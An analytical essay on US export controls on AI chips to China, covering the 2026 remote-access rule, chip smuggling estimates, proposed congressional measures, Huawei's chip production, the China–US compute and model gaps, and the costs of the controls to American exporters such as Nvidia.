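Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could rent thousands of them in Malaysia, where the chips stayed while only the results of the calculations crossed the border. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

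BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a license to ship chips to any data center that the supplier knows will provide an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000 to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. It doesn't restrict renting as such. BIS will decide on applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

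The threshold is about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), or 95 servers with eight chips each. With Nvidia's newer B200, it is only about 333 chips. DeepSeek reported that training V3, its main model of late 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. At the same efficiency, 760 H800s would need about five months. A Chinese lab could therefore still train a model of that generation on rented chips without anyone needing a license, but a cluster this size is tiny by 2026 standards and could not train anything close to the current frontier.

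The rule counts the chips in "linked data centers" together, so a customer can't avoid the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of ten connected buildings. Data centers are linked if they are connected to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ten unconnected sites with different owners may avoid the threshold. They would be little use for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but they could run a finished model for millions of users.

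The rule also applies if a data center's customers change after it buys the chips. A data center in Norway that buys chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese lab above the threshold needs a license at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. The rule applies even when American parts make up only a small share of a product's value, which would normally exempt a foreign manufacturer from US law. Data centers that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

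Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are excluded if the supplier meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without a license for each shipment, while a Malaysian competitor can't. The exclusion doesn't let the American company rent to Chinese customers above the threshold.

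BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in the same document, but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. It also removed some of the ways foundries could clear chips for designers in countries that need a license. The new approach offends fewer governments than the Diffusion Rule did, but smugglers can move to a country outside the five on the list. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list, and Washington has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

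Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal could be challenged. The providers relied on BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014, so it would be hard to punish them for the rentals alone. Cases where the data center was a front for a Chinese buyer are different.

US chip controls still leave a large gap inside the United States. In *No Red Flags*, the research firm SemiAnalysis points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers on American soil and use them from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Export controls don't apply to the chips in these data centers because the chips never leave the country.

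### How many chips get through

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export controls. He also said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation, had smuggled chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). BIS had put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List on 23 November, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). A listing restricts what a company can buy but is not a criminal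 conviction.

Criminal cases provide firmer evidence, but they cover only the schemes that investigators caught. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said that workers in a related operation had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. Few officials enforce the controls abroad, and in 2025 BIS reportedly had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia.

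The most ambitious estimate of the total, from SemiAnalysis, is that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly a million chips.

Part of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records a shipment's first destination, while China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The ratio is weak evidence of smuggling because it would be just as high if all those servers were legal.

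Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each. An eight-chip AI server costs about that much, while an ordinary server costs a small fraction of it. The same customs code covers both kinds, as they acknowledge, so the data can't show how many of each crossed the border. But ordinary servers in the mix would pull the average down, so the figure is hard to explain without a lot of AI servers.

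The public data supports only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 per server, this would be about 27,500 servers, which would draw about 0.4 gigawatts at 15 kilowatts each. The rest of the estimate must come from earlier years, other routes and private sources that outsiders can't check. SemiAnalysis, which sells the detailed data to subscribers, believes that the largest source is re-exports from the United States, which don't show up in the Malaysian figures. It seems well established that chips are smuggled on a large scale, but not exactly how many.

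Companies reacted to the November rule before its first deadline. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

How much the leaks matter depends on how much compute China would have without them. Rhodium Group, a China-focused research firm, estimates that in 2027 the compute installed in the United States will be about six times what Chinese firms can use. If Washington stopped smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licenses, the ratio would be twelve. That estimate combines all three measures, so it doesn't show what stopping smuggling alone would do.

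### Proposed remedies

Congress is close to writing several new chip controls into law. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The negotiated text, released on 8 December, includes the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on it. As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales.

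In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt argues that Congress should keep chip controls out of the defense bill because the controls could harm the American chip industry. Defense bills almost always pass, so a measure inside one gets less scrutiny than it would alone. Supporters of the controls value the defense bill because it is so likely to pass, while separate chip bills can wait in committee for years.

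#### Location verification

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to time a signal's round trip. A trusted server sends a coded question to the chip, which answers using a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most about 100 kilometers of distance. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometers. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, and a smuggler could only delay it.

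The method only shows where a chip is, so it wouldn't reveal that a Chinese lab was renting chips in Johor. A smuggler could also disconnect the chips from the internet. The lack of a response would alert Nvidia or BIS, but by then the chips would be in China and still working.

Nvidia has opposed building in any mechanism that could disable a chip remotely, arguing that hackers would find it and foreign customers would stop trusting American hardware. The concern about trust has some basis, since in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, which the company denied having. But these objections are much weaker against location checks, which can work by timing a chip's response and don't require a kill switch. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had developed optional software that could do something similar.

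#### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips directly, rather than through conditions on shipping them. It could therefore cover Chinese customers of data centers inside the United States. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026, but it isn't among the three acts that Techkoll lists as part of the defense bill.

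Cloud companies would have to find out who is behind each large customer, which is difficult when the customer is a new company in a third country. Some foreign firms might choose a Chinese provider to avoid answering American questions. Allowing some rentals could also help security, because a cloud company, unlike a chip seller, can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. In one of Rhodium's scenarios, Washington deliberately channels Chinese demand through large American cloud companies to gain this leverage. The American advantage in compute in that scenario peaks at seven to one in 2027 and falls to between three and five to one by 2030.

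#### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, as introduced, would press allies to adopt American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If they refused, the United States would apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies, ending exemptions like those the Netherlands and Japan received in 2024.

American toolmakers have a fair complaint about the present arrangement, because Dutch and Japanese competitors can sell and maintain some machines in China that American companies can't. The gap between US and allied controls also gives China time to make its own chips. But CoCom's members accepted common export control lists partly because each had a veto and all feared the Soviet Union. A threat from Washington may lead allies to adopt the same rules but enforce them less willingly, and it gives ASML and its Japanese counterparts a reason to replace the American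 parts in their machines.

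## What the controls have done to China's AI

Four years after the first broad US controls on AI chips, China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, but its best models seem to be less than a year behind. How much of either gap is due to the controls depends on what China would have achieved without them.

### The gap in compute

About 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of their computing power because its companies rely on weaker chips.

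Dan Wang, who writes about China's technology industry, put the ratio at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put it at nine to one. Rhodium Group's forecast of six to one for 2027 includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Smuggling also narrows the gap. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips came to roughly a third of China's total compute by the end of 2025.

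The gap between the largest single sites is wider. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the compute of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated this from satellite images. They calculated roughly how much heat the visible cooling equipment could remove, and from that how much power the chips could draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to judge which chips the buildings probably held.

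The estimate for Horinger is 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses compute as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, and even the upper bound is about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute. The size of a single site matters most for training, which needs many closely connected chips, while a company can serve its users from smaller sites.

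Huawei's chips also need more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the computing equipment at the Horinger site needs 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A server with Nvidia's B200 chips needs about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. China's surplus of electricity makes this less of a problem.

### Huawei's chips

Epoch AI estimated in September that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. That comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. The gap between China and the United States is narrower than the gap between Huawei and Nvidia because China also has many Nvidia chips, bought legally or smuggled.

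By the US measure of chip power, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, is weaker than the one before it.

| Chip | Year | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,000 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 55,000 | 8.0 |

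The likely reason is that Huawei lost access to TSMC. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC through an intermediary, while the 950 depends mostly on SMIC. Each 910C contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, of about 665 square millimeters. Huawei cut them to about 400 in the 950. A single defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often, especially in a less mature factory. Suppose that 70 percent of small phone chips of 137 square millimeters work. At the same density of defects, about 35 percent of the 400-millimeter dies would work, but only 18 percent of the 665-millimeter ones. (The 950 does have advantages, since the DT version moves data faster than the 910C and both versions handle the shorter number formats that newer models use.)

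SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older equipment. This is slower and causes more errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's newest chips.

For now, memory limits Huawei's output even more than processors do. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the months before the US controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, half use a slower kind of memory, about a third use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The HBM controls are therefore only now starting to have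 their full effect, two years after Washington announced them.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. Even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Epoch assumes that China won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Its forecast may prove too low if the prototype machine in Shenzhen leads to working chips by 2028, as Beijing wants.

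Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips, while Huawei already sells one with 384 and plans to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026. In a system that large, distant chips have to share connections, so its speed depends on software that keeps most of the traffic between neighboring chips. Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how well this works.

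Iluvatar CoreX, one of the other Chinese companies that design AI chips, reported that its Tiangai 300 beat Nvidia's H200 on selected metrics, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). A company that selects the metrics can often find some that favor its product, and beating a rival chip in a test is easier than mass-producing one that can.

### Running models and training them

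Chinese chips have done better at running finished models than at training new ones. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. A company can run many copies of a model on separate small groups of chips, so a fault in one group affects few users, while training a large model requires thousands of chips to work in step for weeks.

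DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the failure to unstable, poorly documented software for Chinese chips, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

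Chinese chips may be starting to power training runs, a shift described in Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* questions whether this is technically plausible.

DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei's 950DT chips, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. At Horinger's efficiency, a gigawatt would power about 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 950,000 of these chips. That is about three times as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the cluster will probably take years to fill.

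### What Chinese companies may legally buy

The US thresholds also create a gap between the best chip in the world and the best one a Chinese company can legally buy. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculated that recent rule changes cut this gap from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These figures are close to the B300's TPP divided by that of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could sell to China before, and by that of the H200, which it can now sell there under license.

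Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that the computing performance of Nvidia's best data center chips doubles about every 17 months. If Washington leaves the threshold where it is, the gap will double at the same rate.

How much the change adds to China's compute depends on sales. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the roughly 890,000 chips that IAPS thinks the cap allows would about equal Huawei's output for 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million chips would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. It also argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That seems exaggerated, since by Epoch AI's figures a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be almost four times Nvidia's.

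### The gap in models

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, said in June 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China. Wang gave the same range in November. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives a vaguer estimate of "several months or more". Such estimates are judgments that outsiders can't easily check.

A more explicit method is to count the months between an American model first reaching a certain score and a Chinese model matching it. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. This method compares only publicly available models, so it misses any that American or Chinese labs have not released. It can also understate the lag if a Chinese lab has tuned its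 model to do well on the tests.

Other comparisons use test scores. The anonymous website *US vs China* cites Stanford's AI Index for a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the best American and Chinese models in 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 in early 2023. A gap in scores doesn't show how many months one country is behind, and a test that has become easy for both countries' models will show a small gap however large the real difference is.

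Hacking tests are more relevant to security. In the July 2026 evaluation by British and American government testers, Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models. If each model made ten attempts and all were equally able, a result of one against six would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

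The test covered only one skill in one simulation. A low success rate also matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. With a one-in-ten success rate, 22 independent attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success, provided the failures don't alert the defender. In March no public model had finished a simulated attack of this kind, so Kimi K3 may have been only a few months behind in being able to finish one at all.

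The evaluation was soon out of date. In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81 percent on a different hacking test, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor, The Next Web reported. The score would have been 90.5 percent, but Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. By early December Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Raschka wrote in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg. Alibaba has not released the model's weights.

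### Why the models are closer than the compute

A sevenfold gap in compute produces a less than sevenfold gap in model ability, because each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. Better training methods also keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

Suppose that, roughly as in recent years, the leading labs use four times as much compute each year to train their best models, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. Progress is then as fast as if compute alone had grown 12-fold a year (4 × 3). A country with the same methods and a seventh of the compute would be about nine months behind (log 7 ÷ log 12 = 0.78 years).

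That is close to the published estimates, though partly by luck. The calculation assumes that Chinese labs learn of new methods as soon as American ones do. They learn many methods from published papers, open-weight models and engineers who change jobs, and they can also use distillation, but some methods stay secret. But a country can also concentrate its scarce chips on a few training runs, while American companies use much of their compute to serve customers.

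Comparing the best models also misses much of what compute is good for. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, which proved too generous. But his main argument, that the American advantage lay in total compute, holds whether or not the models match. If two countries had equally good models and one had seven times the compute, it could run about seven times as many copies. Parrack adds that those copies could do AI research, fill jobs across the economy and, if needed, work for the military. A lead in compute therefore becomes more valuable as models take over more work.

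Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind the American lead in chips and cloud services also helps China's developers spread their models. Someone in Brazil can use a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips in an American company's data center, without any Chinese firm needing to own a chip.

### Did the controls slow China or make it self-sufficient?

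China is short of AI chips, its labs choose Nvidia's when they can get them, and its domestic production is stuck at the steps the controls cover, as we would expect if the controls had slowed it. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei couldn't meet demand at home, let alone abroad. Huawei's main obstacles are high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and lithography, which are both under US or allied export controls.

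The rival account is that the controls forced China to build an industry it would otherwise have neglected. If so, Chinese chips should improve faster than they would have in an open market, and Chinese developers should move their software to those chips. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which Chinese labs, short of Nvidia chips, run more work on Huawei's Ascend chips and report faults to Huawei, which then improves the software and designs the next chip around the labs' needs. Nvidia built much of its own software advantage this way. DeepSeek's use of the Ascend 950 suggests that the loop has started, though Huawei's software is still years behind.

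The controls have also pushed Huawei toward techniques that the controls don't cover. Huawei plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, which fits more transistors into the same area without finer printing. China can still import most of the machines that bond the layers. Besi, the Dutch leader in one type of these machines, made 45 percent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. But Huawei's first Ascend chip with stacked circuits isn't due until 2030, and Nvidia plans to stack more advanced circuits in 2028.

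In 2025 a Huawei executive went further and said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei has an interest in making that claim, and its best chip at the time, the 910C, doesn't support it. Engineers who took one apart found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Much of China's apparent self-sufficiency in 2025 came from stockpiles and evasion of the controls.

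It is hard to know what would have happened without the controls. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, so some of Huawei's progress would have come anyway. Chinese labs are also short of money. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in a single year. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even in an open market, American companies would probably have bought far more chips than Chinese ones. But the controls may have caused part of the difference in spending, since a company has little reason to budget for chips it can't buy.

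Nvidia's sales before the controls were tightened allow a rough estimate of the controls' effect. In 2023 Nvidia said that China usually accounted for 20 to 25 percent of its data center revenue. If China had kept a similar share of the world's AI compute, the American advantage would now be about three to one instead of seven to one. By the same calculation as before, Chinese models would be about five months behind instead of nine, so the controls would account for about four months of the lag. The true figure could be much lower, because American spending has grown so fast that China's share might have fallen even without the controls. It could also be higher, because the calculation leaves out what Huawei might have built with TSMC's factories and Korean memory.

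The evidence for the controls' effects is stronger for individual chips than for whole countries. After Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories, its next AI chip had smaller dies and less computing power, which is hard to explain without the controls. The long-run effect is much less certain. The controls may deprive China of several years of compute in the 2020s and still leave it with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s than it would otherwise have had. Whether that trade-off favors the United States depends on when a lead in AI matters most.

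### Is compute the right thing to control?

Even if the controls limit China's compute, they may not prevent the most dangerous uses of AI. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that American policy wrongly treats the compute behind a model as a measure of the threat it poses. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset, is meant for training models to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. No plausible limit on AI chips would stop anyone from building such systems.

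Gupta and Reddie also point to DeepSeek-R1, which matched leading models of its time although DeepSeek trained it on chips that complied with the export rules. This example is weaker because DeepSeek used H800 chips, which the first threshold allowed even though they calculated as fast as the H100. R1 is better evidence that the threshold was badly drawn than that compute is unimportant.

Supporters of the controls can accept the point about small models, since chip controls can be worthwhile without stopping every military use of AI. They target work that takes a lot of compute, such as training the most capable general models and running them in large numbers. In the July hacking evaluation, the models from the country with more compute did much better, although that alone doesn't prove compute was the reason. Compute is also easier to control than the alternatives, because a government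 can stop a shipment of chips but not the spread of a better algorithm.

Gupta and Reddie would rather control AI according to what it can do. They define weaponization as deliberately using an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological damage, to gain a one-sided advantage in a conflict, or to assist with either. A system that could already do any of these things would also count, whatever its developer intended. Regulators would identify these systems with regularly updated tests. The definition seems too broad, since good logistics software can also give an army that kind of advantage. The tests also need a finished model. If a Chinese lab has already published the weights, a US regulator that finds them dangerous can do little about it, whereas chip controls take effect before training starts.

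Their criticism of how Washington sets its limits is more convincing. The government never specified which harm the thresholds were supposed to prevent, so nobody had to show that this harm had become less likely before relaxing them. When Trump agreed to sell the H200 to China in return for a share of the revenue, the debate was largely about commercial interests and competitiveness. A limit tied to a particular danger, such as one set at the compute needed to train a model that can break into well-defended networks, would be harder to bargain away. It would also need frequent revision, because better methods keep lowering the compute required.

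## What export limits cost the exporting country

A country that bans its companies from exporting a product loses revenue, and many people in the American chip industry think it also loses its technological lead. They reason that a chip designer shut out of China earns less and cuts its research, while a Chinese competitor gains those sales and improves its own chips. Chinese programmers would then learn to write software for the Chinese chips, other countries would adopt those chips, and the American product would become one choice among several. Some of these steps could happen without the others, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

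### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Nvidia is the best-known advocate of the argument that export limits hurt the exporting country, and has the most to gain from it. In May 2025, a month after Washington began requiring licenses for the H20, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told investors that "the $50 billion China market is effectively closed to US industry". In the same remarks, quoted in Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia revenue soars, Huang laments China export controls*, he said that China would have AI with or without American chips. He argued that because half of the world's AI researchers are there, "the platform that wins China is positioned to lead globally".

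Export limits lost Nvidia $2.5 billion of planned H20 shipments in the quarter to April 2025, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales but China sanctions take a multibillion dollar toll*. Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion more in orders the next quarter, according to a summary of its earnings call by the software company VectorShift. By November 2025 its data center chip sales to China were close to zero, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025).

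The $50 billion figure is less reliable because it was an estimate of how large China's whole AI chip market would become, which Nvidia would have had to share with Huawei and AMD. In its best year, Nvidia earned $25 billion from customers based in China.

Lifting American export controls might bring back only part of Nvidia's lost sales in China, because the Chinese government has discouraged companies there from buying its chips since the summer of 2025. The US government has considered licenses for the more powerful H200 since January 2026, yet in August Nvidia still assumed no data center compute revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter.

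### From lost sales to lost research

If a company spends a constant share of its revenue on research, losing sales reduces its research budget by that share of the lost sales. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research out of revenue of $81.6 billion, or about 7.7 percent. If it kept that share constant and lost the entire $50 billion Chinese market, its research spending would fall by about $3.9 billion a year, or 15 percent of that quarter's spending at an annual rate.

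For Nvidia this is almost certainly too high. In the quarter to October 2026 Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion and returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders. The $3.9 billion is less than two weeks of those payments. A company with that much spare cash can pay for any research it thinks worthwhile, and is more likely to be short of good engineers than of money. A company with little cash might cut research by more than r × S, because it would lose most of its profit on the missing sales while many of its other costs stayed the same.

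Nvidia's Chinese business shrank, according to regional figures in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, which reproduces part of the company's annual report.

| Fiscal year, ending in January | Total revenue | Revenue from customers based in China | China's share | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% | $8.7 billion |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% | $12.9 billion |
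| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% | $18.5 billion |

In fiscal 2026, Nvidia's research spending rose by $5.6 billion even though its revenue from China fell by $5.4 billion. The company expected lower revenue after the H20 controls and cut the top revenue target in its executives' bonus plan from $190 billion to $160 billion, but it beat even the original target, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia reports $215.9 billion in FY 2026 revenue*. Research spending might have grown even faster with an open Chinese market.

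Nvidia isn't typical of the chip industry. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that losing the whole Chinese market would cost American chip companies $77 billion in sales and $14 billion in research spending in the first year. The lost research is about 18 percent of the lost sales, so r is more than twice Nvidia's. That loss would be serious, but the estimate is for a complete break with China, and most of the chips that American companies sell there are ordinary ones that the AI controls don't cover.

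Makers of chipmaking tools are more exposed, because China has recently bought a third or more of their output. Applied Materials, the largest American one, said in October 2025 that a new rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies would reduce its revenue by $600 million in the following fiscal year. It spends about 12.6 percent of its revenue on research, so r × S would be about $76 million, or 2 percent of its research budget. (Washington suspended the rule a month later.)

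### When the same chips sell elsewhere

The calculation so far assumes that a chip Nvidia can't sell to China goes unsold. If Nvidia can sell a share k of those chips to someone else at the same price, the loss to research is r × S × (1 − k). With k at 90 percent, the $3.9 billion loss falls to $390 million.

At present k is probably high. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in August 2026 that customers' projections implied that revenue would double in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. The company forecast growth of only 70 percent because it couldn't get enough supplies, and Kress expected the shortage to last at least through that year, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026). Wheatley (2026) reported in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Kress, by then also interim chief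 executive after Huang's resignation, raised the forecast to 75 percent in November.

These forecasts allow a rough estimate of the demand Nvidia can't meet. Three reported quarters and a forecast of $130 billion for the fourth add up to about $424 billion for fiscal 2027. Doubling that would give $847 billion, and 75 percent growth would give $741 billion. The difference, about $106 billion, is twice the size of the Chinese market Huang described. Customers may be exaggerating their plans to secure a place in the queue, but they would have to exaggerate a great deal before Nvidia needed Chinese buyers to sell all its chips.

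Scarcity protects Nvidia less well in some circumstances. A sudden ban costs more than one announced a year ahead because it can leave Nvidia with chips already made for China. Nvidia took a write-off on its H20s because it couldn't sell them elsewhere at a good price. Customers also need data centers, energy and capital to use the chips, and Nvidia mentions the availability of all three as conditions for its growth. If American buyers ran out of electricity before Nvidia ran out of chips, Chinese orders would matter again.

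Supply isn't fixed either. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and factory capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that they had reached $390 billion by November. Over several years, Chinese orders would help pay for more capacity.

While the shortage lasts, selling chips to China also has a downside for the United States, because every chip sold there is one an American lab can't have. The January 2026 licensing policy therefore requires exporters to certify that their sales to China won't delay American orders.

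### What happened to other suppliers

Most American exporters don't have a waiting list of customers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on one of its restricted lists. It used a database of supplier relationships to identify 156 such companies and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022. It compared these suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China, but not to anyone on a list.

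In the 20 days after a listing, affected suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5 percent, after adjusting for market movements. The average company lost $857 million in market value, and together the companies lost about $130 billion. In the years after the listing, their revenue was 8.6 percent lower and their employment 6.6 percent lower than at comparison companies. Suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, apparently fearing that these customers might resell the goods. They did not find replacements in the United States or allied countries within three years.

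The listed Chinese companies adjusted better. They found new Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed, and foreign companies that already sold to them earned more. Crosignani and colleagues mention ASML, whose machines Chinese chipmakers bought in larger numbers until the Dutch government restricted the machines' export too.

This is good evidence that export controls cost companies sales and that competitors pick up some of the business. It is weak evidence about research, because Crosignani and colleagues don't report research spending. Capital spending, the closest measure they report, didn't fall significantly, and they infer that the companies' long-term opportunities were largely unchanged. *US China tech controls face problematic diagnosis*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, therefore goes too far in concluding from the study that controls deprive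 American firms of "the revenue needed to keep their lead".

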